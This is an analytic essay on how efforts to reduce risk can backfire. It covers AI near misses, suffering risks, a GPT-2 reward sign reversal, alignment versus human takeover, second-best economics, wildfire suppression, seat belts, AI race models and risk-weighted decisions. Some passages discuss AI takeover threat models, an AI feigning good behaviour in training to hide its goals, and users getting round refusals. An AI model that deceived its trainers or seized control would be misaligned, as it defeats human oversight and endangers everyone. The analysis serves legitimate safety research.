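Near-miss risk peaks when e is 50%. But if B is 100, extra research starts to help once e passes 25%, because the chance of full success is then rising fast enough to outweigh the extra near misses. If B is 300, it starts to help at 37.5%. In this model, extra research always starts to help before near-miss risk peaks, so a rising near-miss risk does not mean that more research would do harm.

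The size of the effort also matters. If B is 100, research that stops when e reaches 25% leaves the world worse off than no research, while research that continues to 75% leaves it much better off.

### One chance in a million

Tomasik gives a calculation suggesting that people who want to reduce suffering could do more expected harm than good by giving an AGI the same goal. Suppose that, by default, the future will contain a millionth of the suffering it could. An AGI that opposes suffering can remove at most that millionth, but one with its goal reversed would create nearly all the rest. If the chance of a reversal is above one in a million, the expected harm exceeds the expected gain.

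The threshold is so low because there is far less suffering than there could be, which leaves much more room to increase it than to reduce it. Happiness is rare in the same sense, so the argument reverses for an AGI that cares only about happiness, which could create a vast amount if it worked and would destroy only a little if it did the opposite. A goal that counts both happiness and suffering would be terrible if reversed, but could bring a huge gain if achieved. If the best future is as good as the worst is bad, the break-even chance of reversal is near 50%.

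Tomasik chose the figure of a millionth for illustration and calls the calculation simplistic. He still thinks concern for suffering is probably quite valuable among people who can study problems like this one, but he is less sure about writing it explicitly into an AGI's goals.

Tomasik also doubts that near misses are worse overall than other kinds of AGI. An AGI with slightly faulty human values might still avoid creating the worst kinds of agony, while one whose only goal was making paperclips might simulate minds in unbearable pain if the results were useful. A near-miss AGI might also misunderstand consciousness and create far fewer beings that can suffer. Tomasik says he does not know enough to have a firm opinion.

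### Suffering risks

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, place near misses in the wider category of *suffering risks*, or s-risks, which they define as risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. A future with such suffering need not be bad on balance. If trillions of people live happily and a small fraction live in torment, that fraction could still suffer more than everyone in history combined. Whether such a future counts as good or bad depends on how much weight one gives to suffering.

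Sotala and Gloor use Bostrom's term *flawed realisation* for an AI that gets human values mostly right but has a flaw that drastically changes the result. An AI that learned its values from human history, for instance, might copy priorities we now reject. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because they feared the drugs would cause improper dreams, which they thought mattered more than the mother's pain. Sotala and Gloor argue that a goal slightly different from one that would produce utopia could lead to much more suffering than a goal completely unlike ours.

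But they also describe how a complete failure of alignment could cause suffering. An AI that did not care about suffering might build workers that feel pain, if pain made them more efficient, or run experiments on simulated people. In that case failure should have a negative value rather than zero. If failure is worth −50 in the funding example, cutting its chance by seven percentage points is worth an extra 3.5, and the break-even value of B rises from 133 to 250.

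Sotala and Gloor therefore still recommend general work on alignment, reasoning that most people do not want vast suffering and an aligned AI would try to prevent it. They also recommend research on fail-safes, such as a simple fallback goal that takes over if the main goal fails a safety check. Another fail-safe, proposed by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is to avoid giving an AI a complete description of human values, so that reversing its goal would not direct it towards anything worse than death.

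In the funding example, a fail-safe that turned the three extra points of near misses into ordinary failures would make the funding worth 4, however large B was. But fail-safes can have near misses of their own. For example, if an AI's fallback goal were to reduce suffering, a rival AI could threaten to create suffering to get its way.

### A reversed reward

A sign error has already happened in AI training, on a small scale. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an attempt to train GPT-2, an early language model, by rewarding it for the kind of text people preferred. Workers showed their preferences by choosing the best of four samples. Then a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward.

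This would usually have produced gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of a penalty designed to keep the model close to ordinary language, so the model was trained to get low ratings while still writing fluently. The workers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model quickly learned to write nothing else. OpenAI described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed only after training had finished.

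The case supports part of Tomasik's argument, because learning what people disliked made the model do worse. It is much weaker evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. GPT-2 could only write text, anyone who read its output could see the fault, and the researchers could discard the model. A lasting disaster would also require that nobody could correct the AI after the error.

Later work shows that people can deliberately reverse a model's behaviour. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes representation engineering, in which developers make a model more or less honest, for example, by altering the activity inside it that corresponds to honesty. The paper also cites evidence that a tiny amount of further training can undo the good behaviour that earlier training produced. Because these changes are deliberate, they don't show how often accidental reversals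 happen.

### Replacing one disaster with another

An effort can also avert one disaster while making another more likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that alignment research may do this. An AGI with the wrong goals might seize control of the world, since power is useful for almost any goal. If the AGI instead did whatever its owners wanted, it would not seize control on its own, but its owners could use it to rule everyone else.

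A partially aligned AGI might be obedient enough to help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, but not reliable enough to rule out a takeover by the AGI itself. Current methods already involve some of this trade-off, because training a model to be helpful and honest makes it more useful to people with dangerous aims. Companies also train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around this.

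Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think the trade-off is inevitable. An AGI aligned with everyone's interests, for example, would not help a few people dominate the rest. They consider good governance especially important, along with technical work to make AI harder to misuse.

To put the problem in numbers, suppose an effort reduces the chance of an AI takeover by t. A share k of that probability moves to a takeover by a person, and the rest moves to a good future worth G. If an AI takeover is worth A and a human takeover is worth H, then

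**value of the effort = t × ((1 − k) × G + k × H − A).**

Let G be 100 and A be zero. If H is −100, the effort helps as long as fewer than half of the averted AI takeovers turn into human ones. If H is −300, it helps as long as fewer than a quarter do. Preventing AI takeover can therefore be worthwhile even if human takeover would be worse than AI takeover, and it is always worthwhile if human takeover would be better.

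### Takeover by a person or by an AI

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note published by Forethought, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that takeover by a person would be worse. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas AI companies reward their models for being helpful and kind, and can monitor them much more closely than society monitors people. Davidson judged the models of early 2025 to be nicer and more honest than most humans. People may also be cruel out of sadism or revenge, which seems less likely in an AI. A human ruler might also make disastrous mistakes that a more capable AI would avoid.

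However, the comparison is between the people and the AIs that would actually seize power. Both may be much worse than average, like the worlds that an effort saves. People who seize power are often callous and self-obsessed. An AI that seized power would be one whose training had gone wrong, and its values are harder to predict than a person's.

This uncertainty can reverse the ranking. Suppose AIs' values score 60 on average and people's score 40, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 40 for AIs and 15 for people. If only the worst tenth of each group would seize power, the AIs that would do so average about −10 and the people about +14.

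Davidson accepts that this selection effect makes AI takeover look worse, but thinks the effect is moderate because whether an agent seizes power depends mainly on whether it respects laws and accepts correction, and only partly on how good its goals are. Training might fail to make an AI obedient and still succeed in making it kind. He is more worried that companies will increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward only productivity. An AI with the resulting drives might use the future for something with almost no human value.

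On LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, readers of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disputed several of these points. One argued that an AI clever enough to take over would behave well in training whatever its goals, because good behaviour earns the reward. That behaviour would then be weak evidence of its values. Another noted that AI systems often learn goals their trainers did not intend, as when a system meant to identify tumours learns to identify rulers instead.

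The same reader argued that an AI takeover is much more likely than a dictatorship to cause human extinction, since hardly anyone wants to wipe out humanity but many possible AI goals would lead to it. The reader added that people living under a dictator still have some chance of a better future, which extinction would rule out. Someone replied that no dictator has ever been able to replace the population with obedient machines, so we do not know how many would do it.

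One commenter pointed out that the relevant worlds for anyone deciding whether to work on alignment are those where alignment only just fails or only just succeeds. An AI that is only just misaligned is more likely to keep some human values, which favours Davidson's view. Another commenter thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard, and expected new training methods to make it hard. The value of A in the formula therefore depends on a technical question that was unsettled when they wrote.

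Some measures help either way. If AI companies protect their models from theft, for instance, they make takeover by either people or AI less likely.

### The theory of the second best

Alignment research may remove one danger while leaving another, the people who control AI. Economists have a general result about such problems. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting the others is generally no longer the best policy.

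In a simple example, a monopoly makes a product that pollutes. Someone would pay 100 for the first unit, 99 for the next and so on, and each unit costs 20 to make and does 50 worth of damage to other people. The monopoly keeps its price high by selling only 40 units, while competing firms would sell 80. The best output is 30, because each unit after that is worth less to its buyer than its production cost and damage combined. The table shows the total value to society, after production costs and pollution, with and without a pollution tax of 50 per unit.

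| | Monopoly | Competing firms |
|---|---|---|
| No pollution tax | 400 (40 units) | −800 (80 units) |
| Pollution tax | 337.5 (15 units) | 450 (30 units) |

Breaking up the monopoly without taxing pollution does great harm, because it doubles output that was already too high. Taxing the monopoly without breaking it up also does harm, because output falls too far. Only doing both improves on the original situation. If the damage were below 20 per unit, breaking up the monopoly would help even without a tax.

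The theorem is more general than the example. Let F(x₁, …, xₙ) be whatever we want to maximise, and let C(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 describe which combinations are possible. At the best point, for every variable i,

F_i / F_n = C_i / C_n,

where F_i is the rate at which F changes with xᵢ, and C_i is defined in the same way. In words, the rate at which we are willing to trade any two things equals the rate at which we can trade them. If something forces one of these equations to fail, the best remaining point will usually break the others too.

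Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, recounts Lancaster's original illustration. One industry is competitive, one is a monopoly that nobody can change, and one is a monopoly that the government regulates. The government should generally let the regulated firm charge more than an extra unit costs to produce, even though holding the price to that cost might seem best, because the unregulated monopoly's prices are also above cost.

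In *Generality Versus Context Specificity*, Lipsey gives a similar case with taxes on three goods. One good has a 10% tax that nobody can remove, and another has none. The best tax on the third good is 4.8%, and abolishing a tax on it does harm unless that tax is above about 9.8%.

OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, is a real example of a polluting cartel. In *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right*, Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues (2025) estimate that OPEC's market power reduced carbon dioxide emissions by more than 67 billion tonnes between 1970 and 2021. They value the avoided climate damage at about $4.1 trillion, which they estimate is more than the cost of the cartel's distortion of oil production.

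The result depends on what people burn when oil is expensive. Hart and Gars (2022) argue in *The black paradox* that market power in oil may raise emissions in the long run, because it encourages the early use of dirty fuels such as coal that would otherwise stay in the ground. Even in this case, with decades of data, whether the cartel is found to raise or lower emissions depends on how much of the energy system the calculation includes.

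### What the theorem proves

The theorem implies that fixing one fault is not guaranteed to help while others remain. This doesn't mean that partial reforms usually do harm, or that we should leave faults alone. To find out whether a particular fix will help, we need to know how the faults interact.

Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, shows that the theorem applies to maximising anything, including moral and political goals, but that its warning holds only for certain kinds of obstacle. He quotes the economist Amartya Sen's example of someone who likes red wine best but would rather have white than a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is closer to red. The theorem concerns less obvious cases, in which small changes in what we do make only small changes in value, so getting closer to the ideal seems bound to help.

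Schwarz explains in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* that the result also requires that the value of one thing depends on how much we have of another, or that the limits on what we can achieve link them in a similar way. Things that are good in themselves may not depend on each other like this. If knowledge and happiness each add to the total separately, falling short on knowledge does not make happiness less valuable.

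The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that policymakers who do not know which way to adjust should follow the ideal rule anyway. Lipsey replied that Ng's own assumptions support leaving things as they are, whatever the current policy is. Ng assumes that each further step away from the best setting does more harm than the last, so a step in an unknown direction risks a larger loss than the gain it might bring, wherever we start. Lipsey also rejects this assumption, because once a tax on peanuts is high enough to stop people buying them, raising it further does no more damage.

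Lipsey still thinks economists can give useful advice about one policy at a time if they choose a narrow enough goal. They can work out which regulation or tax would cut pollution by a given amount at the lowest cost, or where to build a bridge to reduce traffic, without calculating the effect on everyone's welfare.

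## When protection leads to larger failures or riskier behaviour

A near miss does harm because an effort almost succeeds, but protection can also work as intended for years and still make the eventual loss larger. This can happen in two ways that the basic formula leaves out. Protection may delay a failure until more is at stake, or it may make people feel safe enough to take more risks.

### The doomed climber

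Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue against work to make AI safe by comparing it to helping a rock climber who is certain to fall. The climber is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. If she falls now, she will break a few bones. With chalk she will climb higher and still fall, perhaps to her death, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

The argument about AI has four premises:

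1. AI will at some point suffer a safety failure, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

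It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle, and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false. They don't extend the argument to sterilizing surgical instruments or using maintenance checklists for aircraft, because these measures don't obviously make the instruments or the aircraft more dangerous over time.

Delaying a failure does harm when the eventual loss grows faster than the extra time adds value. If each year before the failure is worth 2 and the loss grows by 3 a year, each year of delay produces a net loss of 1, but if the loss grows by only 1 a year, the result is a net gain of 1. Medicine can only delay death, but a later death is usually no worse than an earlier one, and the years in between are worth having.

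The loss from a failure may also stop growing. A climber who is already high enough to die from a fall would lose no more by falling from higher up. Cappelen and colleagues accept this for the climber but doubt that it applies to AI, which might do worse than kill everyone, for example by torturing people.

### How certain failure has to be

Suppose a failure now would cause a loss of 10, and safety measures would delay it until it caused a loss of 14. If failure is certain either way, the measures make things worse. But if they also create a 30% chance that the failure never happens, the expected loss is 0.7 × 14, or 9.8, which is slightly better than a loss of 10 now. The measures break even when the later loss is 10/0.7, or about 14.3.

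More generally, let L be the loss without the measures, M the larger loss after a delay, and n the chance that the measures prevent failure for good. The measures help if (1 − n) × M is less than L, which means that

**n > 1 − L/M.**

| Later loss compared with the earlier one | Chance of never failing needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 29% |
| 2 times | 50% |
| 10 times | 90% |
| 100 times | 99% |
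| 1,000 times | 99.9% |

The argument therefore holds even if failure isn't certain. If an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a later one would kill all 8 billion, the measures would need about a 99.9999% chance of permanent success to avoid raising expected deaths. However, this calculation assumes that the early failure would prevent the later one, and whether that is true matters more than the exact probability of failure.

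### Three replies

Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies, which they call optimism, mitigation and holism.

Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than the danger grows, so failure may never happen. This requires the risk to keep falling. If it stays at 10% a year, failure is eventually certain, but if it starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of never failing is about 81%. However, if the damage from a failure doubles every year while the risk halves, the expected damage is the same each year and the total grows without limit. To prevent this, the risk has to fall faster than the damage rises, unless the damage has a maximum.

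Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so quickly. All safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, such as programmers, regulators and switches that cut the power. Safety also requires precision, which gets harder as the target shrinks, like hitting the centre of a dartboard, whereas almost any use of great power can do damage. Even if AI helps make itself safe, they argue, the balance between its power to protect and to harm would fluctuate, and a brief imbalance could be disastrous.

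These points are strongest if the possible damage is unlimited, because only near-perfect safety would then be enough. If the later loss is only twice the earlier one, a 50% chance of lasting success is enough, and fallible parts can achieve that. Three independent checks that each miss one fault in a hundred together miss one in a million, though real checks often miss the same faults.

People who favour mitigation accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage, as a safety net would for the climber. They reject the second premise because a later failure need not be worse if we are better prepared for it. Cappelen and colleagues answer that mitigation depends on the same fallible people and devices, and that harm is harder to undo than to prevent. They add that mitigation may make the date of failure less predictable, which raises the expected damage if damage grows faster the longer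 failure is delayed. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before failure. A failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage, but an even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 does 125 on average.

A measure that delays a failure can still be worth having if it also makes the failure less severe. Handles fixed to the rock, for example, would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them to slow her fall.

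Holists say we should look beyond the first failure. Some think a more serious first failure would teach us more. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safety measures make one failure worse, they will make the next one worse too. Other holists think the benefits of AI could outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues respond that such benefits are speculative and have harmful counterparts, since an AI that could cure cancer could also create a deadly virus.

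The example in the last version of holism is a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. We can save only the village. Doing so makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly, but we should obviously do it. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but say that AI may be different, because a catastrophe is not certain and an early disaster might lead people to take precautions against a larger one.

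The size of the first failure can be a poor guide to the total harm. Suppose an AI system's power grows by one unit a year, and each accident does damage equal to its power at the time. With an accident every year, the total damage over ten years is 55. If safety measures prevent all the accidents except those in years 5 and 10, the first accident is five times as bad, but the total is only 15.

The argument works better if a small early failure would stop the climb, as a fall from four feet does. Suppose the chance of a final catastrophe is 80% with neither safety measures nor an early accident, but an accident would frighten governments into precautions that cut it to 60%. If the catastrophe is so much worse than the accident that we can ignore the accident's direct harm, safety measures that prevent the accident are worthwhile only if they cut the chance below 60%. Measures that cut it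 only to 70% do harm. The dispute is then about whether safety measures or an early accident would do more to prevent the catastrophe, and the four premises don't settle that.

### Putting out small fires

Firefighters face a version of this problem. They can put out mild fires fairly easily, but the most intense fires escape them. Mild fires also burn dead wood and undergrowth that would otherwise feed later fires.

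In *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) distinguish two effects of putting fires out. The *suppression paradox* is that fuel builds up, which makes future fires harder to control. The *suppression bias* is the immediate effect that if firefighters put out the mild fires, the ones that remain are mostly severe.

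To isolate the bias, they simulated fires with and without suppression. Each run had 1,000 ignitions, and each ignition had the same weather and terrain under every approach to firefighting. They varied either the dryness or the amount of fuel over a range equivalent to 240 years of change, and repeated the runs 40 times, which gave 5 million simulated fires in each set. One approach put out as much fire as possible. Another, called progressive suppression, let mild fires burn and concentrated on the more intense ones that firefighters could still control.

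With maximum suppression, the share of each fire that burned at high severity was on average more than double that with no suppression. Average severity rose by 0.21 on a scale from zero to three, the same increase that 102 years of climate change would cause without suppression. The largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% without suppression. The actual figure in the United States is 98%. Progressive suppression, by contrast, made fires less severe in most conditions.

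The approaches also differed in how quickly the burned area grew.

| Years for the burned area to double | No suppression | Maximum suppression | Progressive suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the climate dries | 39 | 14 | 44 |
| As fuel builds up | 94 | 19 | 133 |

Maximum suppression still reduced the total area burned, and the faster growth started from a much lower level, so these results do not show that putting out fires increases total damage. If suppression doubles the share of burned land that burns severely but cuts the burned area by 80%, the area that burns severely falls by 60%.

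Average damage can rise just because the mild cases have been prevented. Suppose 90 mild fires would do 1 unit of damage each and 10 severe ones would do 50 each, for a total of 590. If firefighters put out all the mild ones, average damage per fire rises from 5.9 to 50, but the total falls to 500. Suppression does harm only if it also makes the severe fires worse, in this example by more than 18%, to above 59 units each.

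Fuel build-up could cause such an increase, but Kreider and colleagues' model leaves it out because it treats every fire as independent of earlier ones. Evidence for it comes from studies of places that have burned before. Stanford University (2026) describes research by Iván Higuera-Mendieta and Marshall Burke using two decades of satellite data. After a low-severity fire, the risk of a very severe one in the same area immediately fell by 92% and stayed lower for up to ten years. The protection reached as far as 5 kilometres beyond the burned land. They estimate that deliberate burning would increase smoke at first but could reduce it overall from the fourth year. Researchers at UC Davis studied more than 700 fires in the western United States that burned over the sites of earlier ones, and found that mild and moderate fires could make later ones less severe for as long as 20 years in some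 climates, even in extreme weather.

The effect may depend on the type of vegetation. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, a study of Catalonia, cites work by Moritz, who found that suppression in California's shrublands affected small fires more than large ones and did not cause large fires in the long term. *Novel wildfire regimes under climate change and human activity* notes that few researchers have monitored the effects of suppression over long periods. The evidence that mild fires protect the surrounding land is therefore stronger than the evidence that a policy of putting them out has increased total damage.

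A mild fire reliably removes fuel even if nobody learns from it, but a small AI failure leaves AI's power unchanged, so it prevents a larger failure only if people respond to it. This difference also weakens the comparison between fires and AI failures.

### When people respond to protection

Expected harm is the probability of a failure multiplied by the loss it causes. Suppose a new rule cuts the probability of an accident from 10% to 6%, and each accident causes a loss of 100. If nothing else changes, expected harm falls from 10 to 6. But if people respond by taking risks that make accidents worse, they offset some or all of the gain.

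| Loss per accident under the rule | Expected harm | Share of the gain that people offset |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | none |
| 120 | 7.2 | 30% |
| 140 | 8.4 | 60% |
| 167 | 10 | all |
| 200 | 12 | 150% |

The break-even loss is 100 × 10/6, or about 167. If riskier behaviour also pushes the probability of an accident back up to 8%, a loss of 125 is enough to cancel the gain.

People may take more risks when they are better protected, which economists and psychologists call risk compensation. It is also called the Peltzman effect, after the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that seat belts might lead people to drive less carefully and so put pedestrians and others at greater risk. If so, a seat belt law might fail to reduce total deaths and might even increase them. The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further in 1982, proposing that people have a fixed target level of risk and adjust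 their driving to meet it. If that were true, riskier driving would always fully offset the added protection.

### Seat belts

In a simple comparison, American states where more people wear seat belts have more road deaths, both inside and outside cars. This seems to support Peltzman, but people may be more likely to wear seat belts where the roads are dangerous, in which case the danger explains both the belt use and the deaths.

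Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, tried to remove this problem. They used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, when every state except New Hampshire passed a seat belt law. They compared each state with itself over time and used the laws to identify changes in seat belt use that were not a response to dangerous roads. They argue that the timing of the laws depended mainly on politics.

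Researchers studying seat belts counted deaths inside cars separately from deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Seat belts can't protect people outside cars, so if more of them die when drivers start wearing belts, the likely reason is more careless driving.

Each extra percentage point of seat belt use saved about 136 lives a year inside cars, after allowing for any extra crashes. Cohen and Einav found no statistically significant effect on deaths outside cars, and a smaller dataset on the number of accidents gave the same result. Raising seat belt use from 68% to 90% would save between 1,500 and 3,000 lives a year. The government estimated 5,536, but Cohen and Einav attribute the gap to how it measured seat belt use, not to careless driving.

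Their margins of error allow for a partial offset. At the top of the 95% range, extra deaths outside cars would cancel about a fifth of the lives saved inside them in one version of the analysis, and about two-fifths in another. They also could not explain one result. Laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a seat belt were associated with about 9% more deaths outside cars in one analysis, but this result disappeared in a different version. Even if it were real, the laws would still prevent many more deaths than they caused, because they cut deaths inside cars by about 6%, and there are about seven times as many of those as deaths outside.

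The offset was probably absent or partial. Earlier studies had mixed results, but several did not account for people's tendency to wear seat belts where driving is dangerous. FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in an atlas of repeated studies, records one successful replication, from 2023. The replication found that the stricter laws reduced deaths inside cars by 5% to 9%.

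Other kinds of protection may produce a larger response. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a review by Hedlund, which found risk compensation in some settings and not in others. The response depended on whether people notice the protection, how much they think it helps, whether they have a reason to change their behaviour, and how much control they have. A driver who puts on a seat belt gains little by driving faster, but a company that can make its product safer may gain a great deal by using the extra safety to build something more powerful.

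### Developers in a race

In 2022 Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and three colleagues developed a model of companies or governments that compete to build a powerful technology and must trade safety against performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes an interactive version. In the model, a breakthrough in safety makes a system of any given performance less dangerous, but it also lets developers build more powerful and riskier systems to beat their rivals, which can cancel the whole benefit.

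A simpler model with one developer shows how that can happen. Suppose the developer's reward equals the system's performance, p, unless there is a disaster, in which case it is zero. The chance of disaster is c × p, where c is the danger added by each unit of performance. The expected reward is

p × (1 − c × p),

which is highest when p = 1/(2c). At that point the chance of disaster is 50%, whatever the value of c. If safety research halves c, the developer doubles performance and the chance of disaster stays the same.

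That can't continue if performance has a limit. The table assumes a limit of 10. The last column gives the expected harm to everyone else if a disaster does damage equal to the system's performance.

| Danger per unit of performance (c) | Performance chosen | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 0.06 | 8.3 | 50% | 4.2 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
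| 0.03 | 10 | 30% | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10% | 1.0 |

Small improvements in safety achieve nothing at first, but large ones help once developers have raised performance to its limit. Modeling Cooperation reports the same pattern in the full model. Safety research may therefore be most useful when developers care little about safety, because they are already at that limit and can't respond by increasing performance. When developers are fairly careful, a small improvement may only encourage them to take more risks.

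The last column combines risk compensation with the climber problem. The chance of disaster doesn't rise in any row, but expected harm rises at first because the systems that fail are more powerful. Safety research has to cut c by more than three quarters, to below 0.025, before it reduces expected harm. These figures leave out what other people gain from better systems, which could make the research worthwhile with a smaller cut in c.

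For safety research to raise the chance of disaster itself, developers have to do more than cancel the improvement. In the one-developer model, let e be the percentage by which the reward grows when performance rises by 1%. Below the limit, the developer chooses a chance of disaster of

**e / (1 + e).**

If e is always 1, the chance of disaster is always 50%. If better safety lets the developer reach a level of performance where e is 2, the chance rises to 67%. So safety research raises the chance of disaster if it allows levels of performance where the reward rises more steeply than before. If the reward levels off instead, e falls and some of the safety gain remains.

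In the model by Trager and colleagues, a safety improvement can raise total risk only if it works at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule determines who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice. The more realistic concern is that competition will offset most of the safety benefit. Regulation can reduce this problem, and so can anything that makes developers bear more of the losses from a disaster.

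How much risk developers take also depends on the kind of race. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled states competing to use a dangerous military technology. Races were usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increased the chance of winning. A state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in performance and too little in safety. If a state learns it is far behind, it may give up, which lowers the risk.

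*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) adds that safety may become more expensive as performance rises. In its model, safety is proportional to p^(−θ) for a given amount of safety spending, where p is performance and θ is the strength of the trade-off. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer spends more on it. A company that uses a safety breakthrough to increase performance may therefore have to spend more on safety to keep the risk where it was.

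AI developers expect a trade-off of this kind. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that safer designs can reduce performance, and aims to reduce that loss. In the model by Trager and colleagues, competition could offset this sort of progress. The document also recommends measuring the trade-off in conditions close to real use, and notes that some designs may improve both safety and performance.

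A design that improves both safety and capability can speed up the race directly, even if nobody decides to take more risks. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how to divide computing power between safety and other uses, and includes a variant in which extra computing for safety also makes AI more capable. Existing safety knowledge also loses value in the model as AI advances, so safety research that speeds up progress would make some earlier safety research obsolete. Neither this model nor DeepMind's plan provides evidence of how developers behave once a safer method is available, whereas Cohen and Einav were able to measure how drivers responded.

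## How caution about risk can reverse the answer

Two people who agree on every probability and value can still disagree about whether an effort does good if one is more cautious and gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Expected value excludes this kind of caution because it weights each outcome only by its probability.

### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher choosing between two nature reserves. She is sure to see 49 new species at the first, and has an even chance of seeing 100 or none at the second. Each new species gives her the same pleasure, so the second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 against 49. Pettigrew thinks it would still be rational for her to choose the first.

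The philosopher Lara Buchak developed *risk-weighted expected utility* to allow for such choices. We start with the value of the worst outcome and add the possible improvement on it, multiplied by a weight. With two possible outcomes, the result is

**worst value + r(p) × (better value − worst value),**

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) is simply p, the result is the ordinary expected value. A cautious person's r(p) is lower than p, for example p².

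Suppose human survival has a 60% chance of being worth +100 and a 40% chance of being worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is +20. But for someone who squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome, survival is worth −100 + 0.36 × 200, or −28, so this person prefers extinction given the same probabilities and values.

In terms of the basic formula, a cautious person prefers survival only if r(q), not just q, is above the break-even point q\*. The table shows how likely a good future has to be for such a person to prefer survival under different functions r.

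| Expected value | r(p) = p^1.5 | r(p) = p² | r(p) = p³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| 50% | 63% | 71% | 79% |
| 75% | 83% | 87% | 91% |

These figures compare certain survival with certain extinction, but most efforts only change the odds. With three possible outcomes, the value in the example is

−100 + r(chance of avoiding the bad future) × 100 + r(chance of the good future) × 100.

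If r squares the probabilities, raising the chance of survival from 50% to 51% lowers this value by 0.27, but raising it from 90% to 91% increases it by 0.14. Squaring makes each extra percentage point count for more than the last, so increasing the chance of a good future is worth more when that chance is already high. The effort changes from harmful to helpful when survival is about 77% likely. For a cautious person, whether the effort helps or harms can therefore depend on the starting probability, which doesn't matter under expected value.

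### Pettigrew's argument

Pettigrew imagines a donor who can give to the Happy Future Fund, which reduces the risk of extinction, or the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a painless end to humanity. The donor can also do nothing. There are four possible futures, and one unit of value is a year of extremely happy human life. The last column gives each future's weight if r(p) is p^1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
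|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

A donation to either charity changes the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the other three probabilities change in proportion. By expected value, the Happy Future Fund is by far the best choice, because a donation to it adds the equivalent of about a billion very happy years of life, while saving 100 young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 years.

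With an exponent of 1.5, the order reverses, making the Quiet End Foundation best and the Happy Future Fund worst. The long happy future is 100 times as likely as the long miserable one, but it now gets only about a fifth as much weight. Most of this change comes from discounting the small chance of the best outcome, since the weight on the worst outcome rises by only half. On these figures, the Happy Future Fund becomes worse than doing nothing once the exponent passes about 1.4. Even an exponent of 1.5 isn't extreme caution, since Sheila would then be as happy with 35 species for certain as with an even chance of 100 or none.

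The argument has four premises:

1. The morally right choice is the one that the correct decision theory recommends, using some of your own attitudes and some that morality sets.
2. The correct decision theory is risk-weighted expected utility.
3. You should use your own probabilities and attitude to risk, if they are reasonable, but the values that morality sets.
4. As things stand, a moderately cautious person who does this will favour the Quiet End Foundation.

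A moderately cautious person should therefore donate to the Quiet End Foundation. Pettigrew also gives a stronger version of the argument that applies to everyone. He imagines eight roped climbers whose leader must decide, without asking them, whether to risk a dangerous stretch. Five would choose to go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because a choice that could seriously harm people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people seem to dislike risk, and future people probably will too, so even a donor who is comfortable with risk may have to choose cautiously on their behalf.

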